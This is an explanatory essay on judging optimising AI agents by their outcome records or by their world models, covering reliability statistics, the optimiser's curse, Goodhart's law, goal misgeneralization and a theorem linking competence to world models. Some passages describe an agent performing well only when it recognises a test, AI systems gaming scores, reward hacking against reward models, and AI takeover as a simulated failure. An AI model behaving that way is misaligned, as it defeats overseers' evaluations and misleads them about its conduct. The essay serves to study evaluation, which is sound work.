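# Judging optimising AI agents by their results or by their world models

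## Two ways to judge an agent that optimises

An optimising agent selects actions by predicting how well each will serve an objective. A simple example is a route planner that compares travel times and picks the quickest road. A more elaborate one is a robot controller that predicts the effects of several movements before making one. To decide how far to trust such a system, people can score its results by measuring how often it succeeds, how much it earns or how long it takes. They can also compare the predictions behind its choices with what happens.

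The two methods use different evidence, and an agent can pass one and fail the other. The question is what claims about future behaviour each method can support, once the assumptions and margin of error are explicit, and whether either is enough alone. Mathematical results come first because their assumptions are stated exactly, followed by laboratory experiments and records of AI systems in testing and use.

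### The parts of an agent

An agent's policy is the rule that determines its next action from what it has seen and the goal it was given. Its objective is what its choices serve, which may not be what its designers intended. An outcome metric is a score that an evaluator computes from the results of the agent's actions, such as a success rate, total reward (reward is the number a training environment returns after each action), or a utility (a number for how good an outcome is).

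Regret measures how far an agent's result falls short of the best achievable result. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) expresses this shortfall as a proportion of the best result. An agent with failure rate δ reaches each goal in some set with at least (1 − δ) times the best possible policy's probability of success. If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. This allows for hard tasks, since an agent that succeeds half the time has zero regret if no policy could do better.

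An agent's world model is whatever in the agent predicts what an action will lead to in a given situation. In the formal results, it is a set of estimated transition probabilities, the chances that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Such a model is checked by comparing its estimates with how often each outcome occurs. If a maintenance robot's model gives a stuck valve a 0.9 chance of opening when the robot turns it, and the true chance is 0.7, the estimate is off by 0.2.

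*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) uses PlaNet to show how the parts of an optimising agent fit together. PlaNet has three learned components: one infers the current state from past observations and actions, a transition model predicts the next state for any action, and a reward model predicts the reward in a state. At every step, PlaNet generates many candidate sequences of actions, predicts the states each would lead to, adds up the predicted rewards and uses the totals to refine the candidates. Its world model is separate from its objective, so either can be wrong while the other is right.

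Few agents have a clearly separate objective and world model. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an "optimizer" as a system that internally searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score highly on an objective explicitly represented inside it. By that definition, a bottle cap is not an optimizer, even though its designer optimised it to keep water in a bottle. A looser definition requires only that expectations guide the choice, so it also includes neural networks whose objective and predictions are spread across their weights. Under either definition, good results are weak evidence that any search or model produced them.

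### A bridge and a tunnel

Suppose a commuter can cross a river by a bridge, which takes 20 minutes, or by a tunnel, which takes 30. Two navigation agents both aim to minimise travel time. Agent A's model contains exactly these figures. Agent B's model has the correct time for the bridge but puts the tunnel at 60 minutes. Every morning each agent compares its two figures and takes the bridge.

After a year, the agents tie on results. Both crossed in 20 minutes every day, the best achievable time, so both have zero regret. They also tie on predictions, because both correctly predicted 20 minutes for every logged trip. The log holds only on-policy observations, meaning data from the situations and actions that the agents' own choices produced. Neither agent ever chose the tunnel, and another year of the same trips would add no new information.

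Then roadworks slow the bridge to 40 minutes, and both agents learn of it. A expects the tunnel to take 30 minutes, so it switches and arrives in 30. B expects the tunnel to take 60 minutes, so it stays on the bridge and takes 40, a regret of 10 minutes. B's predictions about its own trips remain perfect, since it predicts 40 minutes and observes 40. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe how, in general, an agent that wrongly expects an action to be poor will not take it, and so may not get the feedback that would correct the expectation.

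A direct test of the tunnel belief would have shown the difference between the agents before the roadworks began. The evaluator compares each model's estimate of the tunnel time with the time a car actually takes, and finds an error of zero for A and 30 minutes for B. Results can expose the same mistake only when the bridge takes between 30 and 60 minutes, because B chooses the wrong route only in that range. Below it both agents use the bridge, and above it both use the tunnel. An evaluator who tried the agents with the bridge at 20 minutes and again at 70 would see no difference between them.

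The evaluator needs to be careful about what counts as an observation of the tunnel. B's figure might come from accurate data. Suppose other drivers used the tunnel only on days when the bridge was shut and everybody queued. Their trips averaged 60 minutes, but a car that enters the tunnel on an ordinary morning still gets through in 30. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) states the distinction formally. Let H be the history so far, A the action and Y the outcome. A model that predicts outcomes given the actions people happened to take, p(Y | H, A), does not necessarily predict the outcome when someone imposes the action, P(Y | H, do(A = a)). An agent choosing a route needs the second kind of prediction. So the evaluator has to send a car through the tunnel or justify treating the old trips as if someone had assigned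 the routes.

### What a certificate can claim

Someone certifying a navigation agent might claim that it did well in the test, that it will do well elsewhere, or that it pursues the intended goal. People can easily infer one claim from another, but each needs its own support.

The trip log shows whether an agent did well in the test, and both A and B did. To conclude that either will also do well in future, the evaluator must assume that future cases will resemble the tested ones.

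To do well elsewhere, an agent has to cope with distribution shift, a difference between the conditions it was tested in and those it is used in. Machine-learning researchers usually use the term for a gap one stage earlier. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) defines it as systematic differences between the training and test distributions. The roadworks are a mild distribution shift, and A still performs well when they appear, while B does not.

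An agent can also keep its skills when its environment changes but use them to pursue the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agents received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent could score equally well by trying to get the coin or by trying to go right. When the experimenters moved the coin to random places, the agents still got past the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, but they generally ignored the coin. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, but choosing that fix requires knowing which two goals to distinguish.

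Langosco and colleagues suggest that an agent's capabilities correspond roughly to its grasp of how the environment behaves, and its goal to its grasp of the reward. This distinction affects the choice of test, as a third navigation agent shows. Agent C's model is accurate, with 20 minutes for the bridge and 30 for the tunnel, but its objective is to stay above ground. It takes the bridge whether the crossing takes 20 minutes or 40, so its log matches B's trip for trip. Testing the tunnel figure distinguishes B from C, but it cannot distinguish C from A, because C's model contains no error.

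B and C also need different repairs. Correcting B's figure makes B switch to the tunnel, but C's model has no error to correct. Ngo and colleagues point out that improving the transition model in a planner like PlaNet can even do harm, because an agent with a biased reward model will then plan more competently towards the wrong goal. An accurate world model is therefore not proof that the agent is pursuing the right objective.

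In real systems, it is often hard to tell whether an agent has lost a skill or learned the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) attributes a failure to a wrong goal only if the system is still capable of achieving the intended one in the new setting; otherwise it counts the case as a failure of capability. That condition can be hard to check. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025), a robot policy in simulated video was told to put an unfamiliar pink brush in a bowl but headed for a familiar banana. The team classes this as a failure to follow instructions. A success score of zero would not show whether the policy had failed to recognise the brush or had learned to go for things like bananas.

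### Three things that people call a world model

Researchers use the term "world model" loosely. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) notes that it lacks a precise definition, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) allows it to cover more than predictions of how an environment changes. Whose model it is matters most for judging agents, because evidence about one kind of model does not automatically apply to another.

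The most familiar kind of world model is the one an agent uses to act. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) split their agent into a large network that learned a compressed model of a game environment and a small controller that learned to act on the model's features. The designers of such an agent know where its model is. But nobody deliberately builds a world model into an ordinary neural network, and finding information about the world inside the network does not prove that the network uses it.

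*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) therefore distinguishes containing a world model from using one. A network contains a world model if some simple function can read a simplified state of the world from its internal activity. The model is causal if it also helps to determine the output. The paper's example is a network that earlier researchers had trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, in which a single neuron tracked the writer's sentiment. The network produced negative text when that neuron was fixed at zero and positive text when it was fixed at one. Li and colleagues also do not accept perfect accuracy as proof of a world model, since a lookup table of move sequences could predict every board in tic-tac-toe. However, their criteria cover only how a network represents the present state, and they leave the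 effects of actions, which the tunnel test is about, to later work.

An observer can sometimes reconstruct an agent's model from its behaviour, without inspecting its internals. The observer can raise the reported bridge time minute by minute and note when each agent changes its route. A switches at 30 minutes and B at 60, so those are the tunnel times in their models. Richens and colleagues use a similar idea in a proof that competence on certain goals can imply a world model. They offer an agent either-or choices between goals and infer transition probabilities from what it picks. But the observer has to know the agent's goal. C never switches, so an observer who assumed it was minimising travel time would wrongly infer that its model contains an absurdly long tunnel time.

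The observer's assumption about the agent's competence also matters. If the agent does nearly as well as possible in the real environment, the method of Richens and colleagues recovers the real transition probabilities to within an error bound. If the agent does well only by the standard of its own model, the method recovers that model, including its mistakes, which is how it reveals B's 60. The method does not show in either case that the agent uses the reconstructed model for planning, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge.

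Robotics researchers increasingly use "world model" to mean a separate simulator for evaluating an agent. The Gemini Robotics Team adapted Veo, Google's video-generation model, to turn a starting image and a series of robot poses into video of what the robot's cameras would see. The robot's policy acts in the generated scene for eight seconds, and human evaluators mark success or failure. Across 80 combinations of scene and instruction, the simulated trials gave an accurate ranking of eight versions of the policy, but lower success rates than real trials. The results are therefore good enough for choosing between two versions, but not for estimating how often either will succeed.

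In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) likewise judge a simulator chiefly by how well simulated success rates correlate with real ones across policies. They found that responding faithfully to the robot's actions over long sequences mattered more than producing realistic images.

A mistake in this kind of simulator is the evaluator's mistake, whatever the agent's own model contains. The bridge took 40 minutes, so a traffic simulator that wrongly put the tunnel at 60 would have scored B's decision to stay on the bridge as correct and penalised A for switching.

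## What a record of results can establish

An evaluator can score an agent's results without seeing its internals or knowing how it works, and so can use the same test on a planner with an explicit world model and a neural network that nobody can interpret. The score also reflects the whole system, including parts that nobody thought to inspect. If a navigation agent has perfect travel times but a faulty clock, it will still get the commuter to work late, and the delay will appear in a log of her arrivals. Above all, people want results from an agent, and the commuter cares about the tunnel estimate only because it affects when she arrives.

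If certain assumptions hold, a record of results can also support a prediction with an explicit margin of error. The simplest case is an agent that has never failed.

### From a clean record to a failure rate

Suppose an agent has the same chance p of failing on every run, whatever happened on the others. Its chance of completing n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. An evaluator who has seen n runs without a failure can find the largest p that would give such a record at least a 1-in-20 chance by setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n.

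Under the statistical rule of three, n runs without a failure imply, with 95% confidence, that an agent's failure rate is at most about 3/n. This means that an agent with a failure rate above the bound would produce so clean a record less than 5% of the time. The probability that this particular agent is below the bound is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how common bad agents were to begin with.

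After 3,000 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. If people use the agent a million times a day, that bound allows up to 1,000 failures a day. The true number may be zero, but the evaluator would need 3 million runs without a failure to lower the bound to one a day.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years.

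Real fleets will have some fatal crashes, so the evaluator has to estimate the rate from those crashes. Estimating it to within 20% with 95% confidence takes about 96 fatal crashes. The table gives the miles needed for three kinds of claim at the same confidence level.

| What the test must show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
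| Rate no higher than the human one, from a clean record | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A larger fleet can drive the required miles sooner, but it doesn't change how many are required. For crashes and injuries, some of these distances are feasible, so a record of results can settle useful questions about them. Deaths require far more miles, and the number grows as the car's advantage over human drivers shrinks. Demonstrating a 5% improvement in the death rate would take 215 billion miles.

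*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) covers stricter requirements, such as a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A single copy of software that just met this standard would run for about 1.14 million years, on average, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait to 114 years, but one failure gives only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

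Finding and fixing bugs does not solve the problem. Butler and Finelli took data from an experiment in which successive repairs had cut one program's chance of failure per input from 0.98 to below 0.001. Extrapolating the trend, they estimated that the program would need 23 repairs to reach the one-in-a-billion target. Finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. Repairing a program or retraining an AI agent also produces a different version, so the old version's failure-free runs do not automatically count towards the new one's record.

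Specialists in software reliability have long accepted this limit. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the levels of reliability that can be scientifically justified are "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for critical software but acknowledges that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

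### Assumptions that an optimising agent can break

These figures assume that the runs are independent, that conditions stay the same, that the score measures what people want, and that the agent behaves the same way in tests and in use. Ordinary software can violate some of these assumptions, but an optimising agent makes all of them less reliable because it chooses its actions for their effects.

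The bound assumes that the runs are independent. If an evaluator's 3,000 runs consist of 30 scenarios repeated 100 times each, and the agent's success depends entirely on the scenario, the evaluator has only 30 independent trials, and the bound rises from 0.1% to about 10%. It is easy to mistake repeated runs for independent ones with optimising agents, because an agent that has found a good plan will keep using it. The commuter's log in the bridge example records a year of trips that all repeat the same choice.

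Separately built agents that check one another may not provide independent evidence, because they may fail on the same inputs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one conventional program on a million test inputs. Different versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testing may miss rarer shared failures altogether. For example, if two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will probably not reveal it.

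The conditions matter because software does not wear out. Butler and Finelli point out that a program is either correct or incorrect, and its failures look random only because its inputs vary. A failure rate therefore describes both the program and the inputs it receives. Suppose an agent always fails in one situation and never in any other, and that situation makes up 1 in 10,000 test runs but 1 in 100 uses. The agent has a 74% chance of completing 3,000 test runs without a failure, but it will fail in 1% of uses, ten times the bound.

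An optimising agent can cause such a change itself. A navigation agent that finds a quick tunnel and sends every subscriber through it will fill the tunnel with traffic. The trips that made the tunnel look quick happened before the agent started recommending it.

It is safe to assume that a valve behaves the same way in tests and in use. The assumption is less safe for an agent whose objective conflicts with the evaluator's and whose world model distinguishes tests from use. Such an agent may achieve more of its objective by performing well only when tested. More test runs do not help in that case, because three million clean runs, like three thousand, show only how the agent behaves when tested. This possibility matters in practice because current AI systems sometimes recognise that they are being tested.

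### Why the winning score is too high

Developers usually train many versions of an agent, score them all and keep the best. This selection distorts the record even if every individual score is fair. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

Suppose 100 agents all deserve exactly 70 points on a test whose random error has a standard deviation of 2 points. The luckiest of 100 draws from a bell curve lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so the winner will typically score about 75. Choosing the highest score introduces a bias, even though each score is unbiased on its own, because luck helps an agent to get chosen.

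Even with only three equally good options, the expected overestimate is 0.85 standard deviations. It shrinks when the options differ in quality, because the best one is then often chosen on merit, but more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) explain in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* that their simulation contained an error. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected overestimate is 0.54 standard deviations, not 0.22.

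A clean record is also weaker evidence if the agent was selected for having one. Suppose 100 agents each have a failure rate of 0.15%. Each has only about a 1% chance of completing 3,000 runs without failing, but there is a two-in-three chance that at least one of them will. A developer who released that agent and applied the rule of three would claim a failure rate of at most 0.1%, when the true rate is 0.15%.

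The same thing happens when an optimising agent picks the plan with the highest predicted result. Even if its predictions are right on average, the one for the chosen plan will tend to be too high. An agent's forecast of its own success therefore needs correcting before anyone relies on it.

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction, which pulls each estimate towards what the evaluator would have expected before the test. If the agents' true scores and the test's errors both follow bell curves, with standard deviations a and b respectively, the corrected score lies a²/(a² + b²) of the way from the group's average to the observed score. If a and b are both 2 and the average is 70, an observed score of 75 becomes 72.5. If the agents' true scores do not differ, a is zero and 75 becomes 70.

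Evaluators can estimate a from the scores themselves with a hierarchical analysis of the kind that *The optimizer's curse* (2026) attributes to Smith and Winkler. If 100 scores vary no more than the test's error alone would explain, there is little sign of any real difference and the correction is almost total. The method works well if the evaluator knows roughly how large the errors are and how they are distributed. Errors in the measure itself can be much harder to characterise.

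### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. For an AI agent, the regularity is the link between a score and what the score is meant to represent. Training or selecting an agent for a high score can weaken that link. Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways in which this happens, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives simple models of them.

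The regressional kind generalises the optimiser's curse. If a score equals the true goal plus random error, anyone who selects for high scores also selects for error. The highest scorer may still be the best choice, but its true value will usually be lower than its score.

In the extremal kind, the score tracks the goal under ordinary conditions but stops tracking it at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Its readings may predict storm damage well for years and then fail in the worst storm. Optimisation pushes towards extremes, where there may be no past data. *Embedded Agency* considers this kind more worrying because the change may be sharp and come with little warning, whereas Bayesian statistics can handle the regressional kind.

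The causal kind arises when an action changes the relationship between the score and the goal. A company may choose a site for windmills by measuring the wind there, but building enough windmills slows the wind. Similarly, a teacher can raise the measure of learning by altering grades, without students learning any more.

In the adversarial kind, someone with a different goal exploits the score. In a possibly untrue story from colonial India, the British authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people bred cobras. An AI agent can act similarly if its reward depends on a score that it can raise without doing the work, and AI systems have gamed their scores in comparable ways.

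*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional category does not seem to be what the original law was about. Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that their categories do not match the original discussion. The distinction between random error and the other categories still matters because an evaluator can correct for random error with a formula, but cannot use one to work out from a record of results what happens at extremes no agent has reached or through exploits no agent has found.

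El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimising the score too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur, determines which form applies.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses a related problem. The score is U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of a large X falls more slowly than any exponential, so very large errors are rare but not negligible. A bell curve is light-tailed because its large errors become rare much faster.

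Suppose someone keeps only the options that score above a threshold, and then raises the threshold. If the error X is sufficiently light-tailed and independent of the true value V, and V has no upper limit, the average true value of the remaining options grows without limit. If X is heavy-tailed enough and V has a much lighter tail, that average falls back to what a random choice would give. A very high score then almost always comes from a very large error, because such errors are much more common than equally large true values.

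Kwa and colleagues apply this to the training of language models with human feedback. Developers train a reward model to predict human judgements, then train the language model to get a high reward. They usually add a penalty for differing from the original model, based on the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. They hope this will keep the language model to outputs for which the reward is accurate.

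With heavy-tailed errors, the penalty cannot guarantee this. A policy can copy the original model almost all the time and, with a small probability c/t, produce an output with a reward above t. These rare outputs add roughly c to the average reward. As t grows, they become rarer and the penalty for them shrinks to zero. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policies can therefore earn an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no penalty and be no more useful than the original model. For example, a policy that earns a reward of 1,000,000 once in 10,000 outputs gains about 100 points per output on average. A person who reads 3,000 of its outputs has a 74% chance of seeing none of the high-reward ones.

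Experiments by Kwa and colleagues suggest that this extreme case may not be common at present. In the two open reward models they examined, the reward distributions mostly looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous result. But light tails are enough only if the errors are independent of the true value, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that they are. In one of their counterexamples, the error averages zero at every true value, but only mediocre options, those with true values between −1 and 1, have any error. The highest scores then come almost entirely from mediocre options, and raising the score threshold further never lifts the true value out of that range.

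Kwa and colleagues think such dependence may explain an earlier finding by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), who saw true performance fall when they optimised too hard against small reward models. An evaluator therefore needs to know more about a score's errors than their average size before trusting a high score.

### What further tests can restore

A fresh test set removes the optimiser's curse. The developer uses one set to choose among the 100 agents and a second to score the winner, whose luck on the first set does not carry over. The winner then scores 70 on average, which matches its true ability, and the rule of three applies again to its clean runs. This works only while the second set plays no part in the choice. A developer who returns to the other 99 agents whenever the winner scores poorly on the second set is using that set to choose too.

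Testing an agent on new questions does not remove errors shared by the training reward and the final score. If both depend on human raters who prefer confident answers, the agent can do well on both by sounding confident. The evaluator needs a second measure whose errors have a different source, such as a check of the answers against facts.

Stress tests let an evaluator observe many cases of a rare condition without waiting for them to occur. If ice forms on the bridge on one trip in 1,000, it would take 3 million ordinary trips to see 3,000 icy ones, but the evaluator can stage 3,000 directly. If the agent fails on none of them, it fails on at most 0.1% of icy trips, which is one trip in a million overall. This calculation requires staged ice to resemble real ice and the evaluator to know how often ice occurs. It doesn't cover hazards that nobody thought to stage. A milder test can also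 be more informative than a harsher one. In the bridge example, only a moderate delay exposes the false tunnel estimate.

Testing faster than real time can help in special cases. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a day, each taking a tenth of a second to test, could be tested to their one-in-a-billion standard in about 1.3 years. But they warn that systems with infrequent inputs usually take longer to process each one, and that someone must also check whether the answers are right. Testing an AI agent that works for hours on each task can be sped up only by running many copies at once. Kalra and Paddock recommend using simulation and scenario tests to supplement test driving of self-driving cars, but they expect some uncertainty to remain when the cars go on sale.

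Evaluators can also search deliberately for failures. Random sampling seldom reaches the extremes, so Kwa and colleagues also used an algorithm that altered text step by step to obtain higher rewards. A successful search proves that a failure exists, but it doesn't show how often the failure will occur in use. An unsuccessful search is harder to interpret. Kwa and colleagues' search found no rewards large enough to cause the catastrophic case, but they could not rule out extreme rewards among the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. An evaluator can measure a search's power by planting known failures and counting how many it finds, but the result applies only to failures like the planted ones.

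In *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models* (2025), Adam Kalai, who works on safety at OpenAI, proposes testing the code that trains a model instead of the finished model. Evaluators would run the whole training process in many simulated environments, each with its own synthetic data and simulated inhabitants. A program would check each environment for failures, such as the AI having taken control. Evaluators could let a simulated disaster unfold and observe consequences that would be too dangerous or slow to test in reality.

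The guarantee has the same form as the rule of three, with environments in place of runs. If evaluators draw 300 environments independently from some distribution and the process succeeds in all of them, they can be 95% confident that its chance of failing in the next draw is at most about 1%. Each environment needs its own training run, and Kalai acknowledges that the cost is a serious obstacle. In April 2025 he said that no paper on the proposal existed yet.

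This approach could restore some of what ordinary tests lose. The evaluators sample the environments themselves, so they can make the samples independent. They can also follow each model from its simulated tests into its simulated use, and count it as a failure if it behaves well only under test. But someone still has to write the metric that detects failure, and developers who adjust the training process until it passes the check will need fresh environments for a fair result.

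The hardest assumption to justify is that the real world is a plausible draw from the same distribution as the simulations, since the guarantee covers only further draws from that distribution. Kalai argues that a broad range of simulations is safer than a single attempt to copy reality, which might be wrong. A broad range helps if the simulators make different mistakes. If they all leave out the same important feature of the real world, running more of them tightens the bound for simulated worlds but leaves the risk in the real one unknown.

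## What success proves about an agent's world model

An agent's test results support claims about how it will perform in similar conditions. They would support much broader claims if success also proved that the agent had an accurate world model, because an agent can use such a model on tasks it has never tried. Recent theorems show that success on certain tasks does prove something of this kind, but evaluators may find the theorems' assumptions hard to check.

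### The agent structure problem

John Wentworth and Alex Altair, who study the theory of agency, call the general question the agent structure problem. The problem is whether a system that behaves like an agent, by reaching its goals in many circumstances, must also have an agent's internal structure, which would include a world model and a process that uses the model to choose actions. Wentworth calls a proof of this kind a selection theorem, because it shows that selecting systems for a certain behaviour also selects for a certain structure.

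Behaviour alone cannot guarantee that an agent has an internal world model, because a big enough lookup table can reproduce any agent's behaviour. A table listing the best action for every situation and goal would do as well as the best planner. A theorem must therefore either rule out such tables, for example by limiting the system's size, or conclude only that anyone who knows what the system would do in enough cases can work out how its environment behaves.

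Success does not obviously prove that an agent has a world model at all. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so a robot could act intelligently by reacting to what it senses. Developers have since trained many agents without an explicit world model, and some of them cope with a wide range of tasks.

In the mid-20th century, the decision theorist Leonard Savage showed that if an agent's choices satisfy certain axioms of rationality, the agent behaves as if it were maximising expected utility under some set of beliefs. But those beliefs may have nothing to do with the real environment. Richens and colleagues point out that an observer may be able to assign a world model and a utility function even to a policy that acts completely at random and has learned nothing. They wanted a proof that a successful agent has learned how its environment works.

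### The good regulator theorem

The cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby made an early attempt at such a proof in their 1970 paper *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. A regulator is anything that acts on a system to keep some outcome steady, as a thermostat does with temperature. Conant and Ashby measured steadiness by entropy, which is zero when the outcome is always the same and higher when the outcome is less predictable.

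The theorem is weaker than its title suggests. As Richens and colleagues explain, it shows that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that minimises entropy must have a deterministic policy, one that always takes the same action in the same state. Conant and Ashby interpreted this mapping from states to actions as a model of the system.

A constant policy can satisfy Conant and Ashby's theorem. Suppose a greenhouse controller can open or close the vents, and closing them keeps the greenhouse at exactly 20 degrees in any weather. A controller that always closes the vents regulates the temperature perfectly, and its policy is deterministic, so it counts as a model of the weather by the theorem's standard. But it does the same thing in sun and snow, so its behaviour contains no information about the weather.

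The bridge example has the same weakness. Taking the bridge every day was the best policy, but it revealed nothing about the tunnel. Nayebi (2026) guards against this in *What Capable Agents Must Know* by requiring varied tests. If almost every test has the same right answer, an agent can score well by always giving that answer, so he assumes that each of two opposite answers is clearly right in a reasonable share of cases.

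### What Richens and colleagues assume

Richens and colleagues prove their result for a simple kind of environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent always sees which state it is in, and the transition probabilities never change. The agent can reach any state from any other, so it can recover from any mistake.

In the simplest goals, the agent must reach one of a set of states, or take a particular action in one of them, either now, at the next step or at any time in the future. The evaluator can join these goals into a sequence or offer several sequences as alternatives, and the goal depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

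Richens and colleagues make only two assumptions about the agent. Its policy is deterministic, and its failure rate, measured against the best possible policy, is at most δ for every goal of depth up to n. The agent can have any architecture and any training, and it need not satisfy Savage's axioms.

Their Theorem 1 states that such an agent's policy determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P in the environment, with an error of at most

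|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The bound shrinks as the failure rate falls or the goals get deeper. In this sense, an agent that does well enough at long tasks contains an accurate world model, whether or not anyone built one in. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt (2024) covers agents that adapt to changes in the environment rather than to new goals.

### How choices reveal a probability

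Suppose a maintenance robot has a 0.7 chance of opening a stuck valve each time it turns the valve. The evaluator lets the robot choose which arm to raise first, and the robot can't change its choice afterwards. It then turns the valve ten times, returning it to its stuck position between turns. If the robot raised its left arm, it succeeds if the valve opens at most k times, and if it raised its right arm, it succeeds if the valve opens more than k times.

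The proof isolates a single transition probability by using a goal with no deadline and an environment where the robot can always get back to a stuck valve eventually. The robot's chance of success therefore depends only on how often the valve opens.

A perfect agent raises its right arm if k is 6, because the chance of more than six openings is 65%, and its left arm if k is 7, because the chance of at most seven is 62%. The evaluator increases k from zero, notes the value at which the robot first raises its left arm, and divides it by the number of turns, which here gives 7/10, or 0.7. The evaluator needs only the robot's first move each time, so the robot never has to touch the valve.

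An imperfect agent may choose the worse alternative, but only when the two are close. With a failure rate of 0.1, the worse alternative must be at least 90% as likely to succeed as the better one. In this example, any agent with a failure rate below 0.38 has to switch at exactly seven. The estimate of the true probability is still coarse with only ten turns, because a perfect agent would also switch at seven if that probability were between about 0.645 and 0.74.

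The general bound comes from the same reasoning with m turns. Let X be the number of openings and k* the value at which the agent switches. An agent with failure rate δ can switch at k* only if X ≤ k* and X ≥ k* each have a probability of at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). For a perfect agent this fraction is one half, so k* is the median number of openings. The one-sided Chebyshev inequality puts k* within √(mP(1 − P)/(1 − δ)) of the average number of openings, mP. Dividing by m bounds the error in the estimate k*/m. Each turn needs two sub-goals, one for turning the valve and one for the outcome, and the arm movement adds another. The goal depth n is therefore 2m + 1, and substituting m = (n − 1)/2 gives Theorem 1.

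### How large the error can be

If a transition probability is 0.5, the goals have depth 51 and the agent's failure rate is 0.1, the error bound is the square root of 0.5/(50 × 0.9), or about 0.105. The estimate must therefore lie between about 0.395 and 0.605. Halving the bound requires goals about four times as deep.

Greater depth can compensate for a high failure rate. If the agent succeeds only a tenth as often as the best policy, the bound rises to 0.32 at depth 51 but falls back to 0.105 at depth 451. Richens and colleagues conclude that even an agent that usually fails must have a highly accurate world model if it can hold its failure rate at some fixed level below one on very long tasks.

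The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. Suppose that turning the valve has a 1% chance of bursting a pipe. At depth 51 the evaluator can ask about 25 turns, and the most likely result is no burst. A perfect agent would bet on no burst for any probability up to about 2.7%, so the evaluator would record the risk as zero. These queries cannot distinguish an agent that accounts for the 1% risk from one that treats a burst as impossible. To detect a one-in-a-million risk this way, the evaluator would have to ask about roughly 700,000 turns, which means a goal depth of about 1.4 million. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect agent, or one with a limited goal depth, may not need to learn some unlikely transitions.

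### Why immediate goals prove nothing

Theorem 2 covers agents whose goals all concern the next step. Such an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to succeed. It makes the same choice whether its two actions have success chances of 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1.

The proof uses an environment in which every action has the same effect. Every policy is optimal there for immediate goals, whatever the transition probability is. An observer who knows only that an agent is perfect at immediate goals cannot rule out this environment, and so cannot use the agent's choices to bound any single transition probability. Perfect scores on many one-step tasks are therefore no better evidence of a world model, in this sense, than a perfect score on one.

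### A test in a small environment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of experience gathered by acting at random, with ten agents for each amount. The agents then planned using models they had built from that experience. The recovery method had access only to the agents' choices.

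For agents with 10,000 steps of experience, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.066 with a maximum query depth of 10 to 0.034 with a maximum of 50, and levelled off at 0.031 from a depth of 200. For agents with 500 steps, it fell only from 0.171 to 0.155, even at a depth of 600. Deeper queries probably stopped helping because the remaining error was in the agents' own models.

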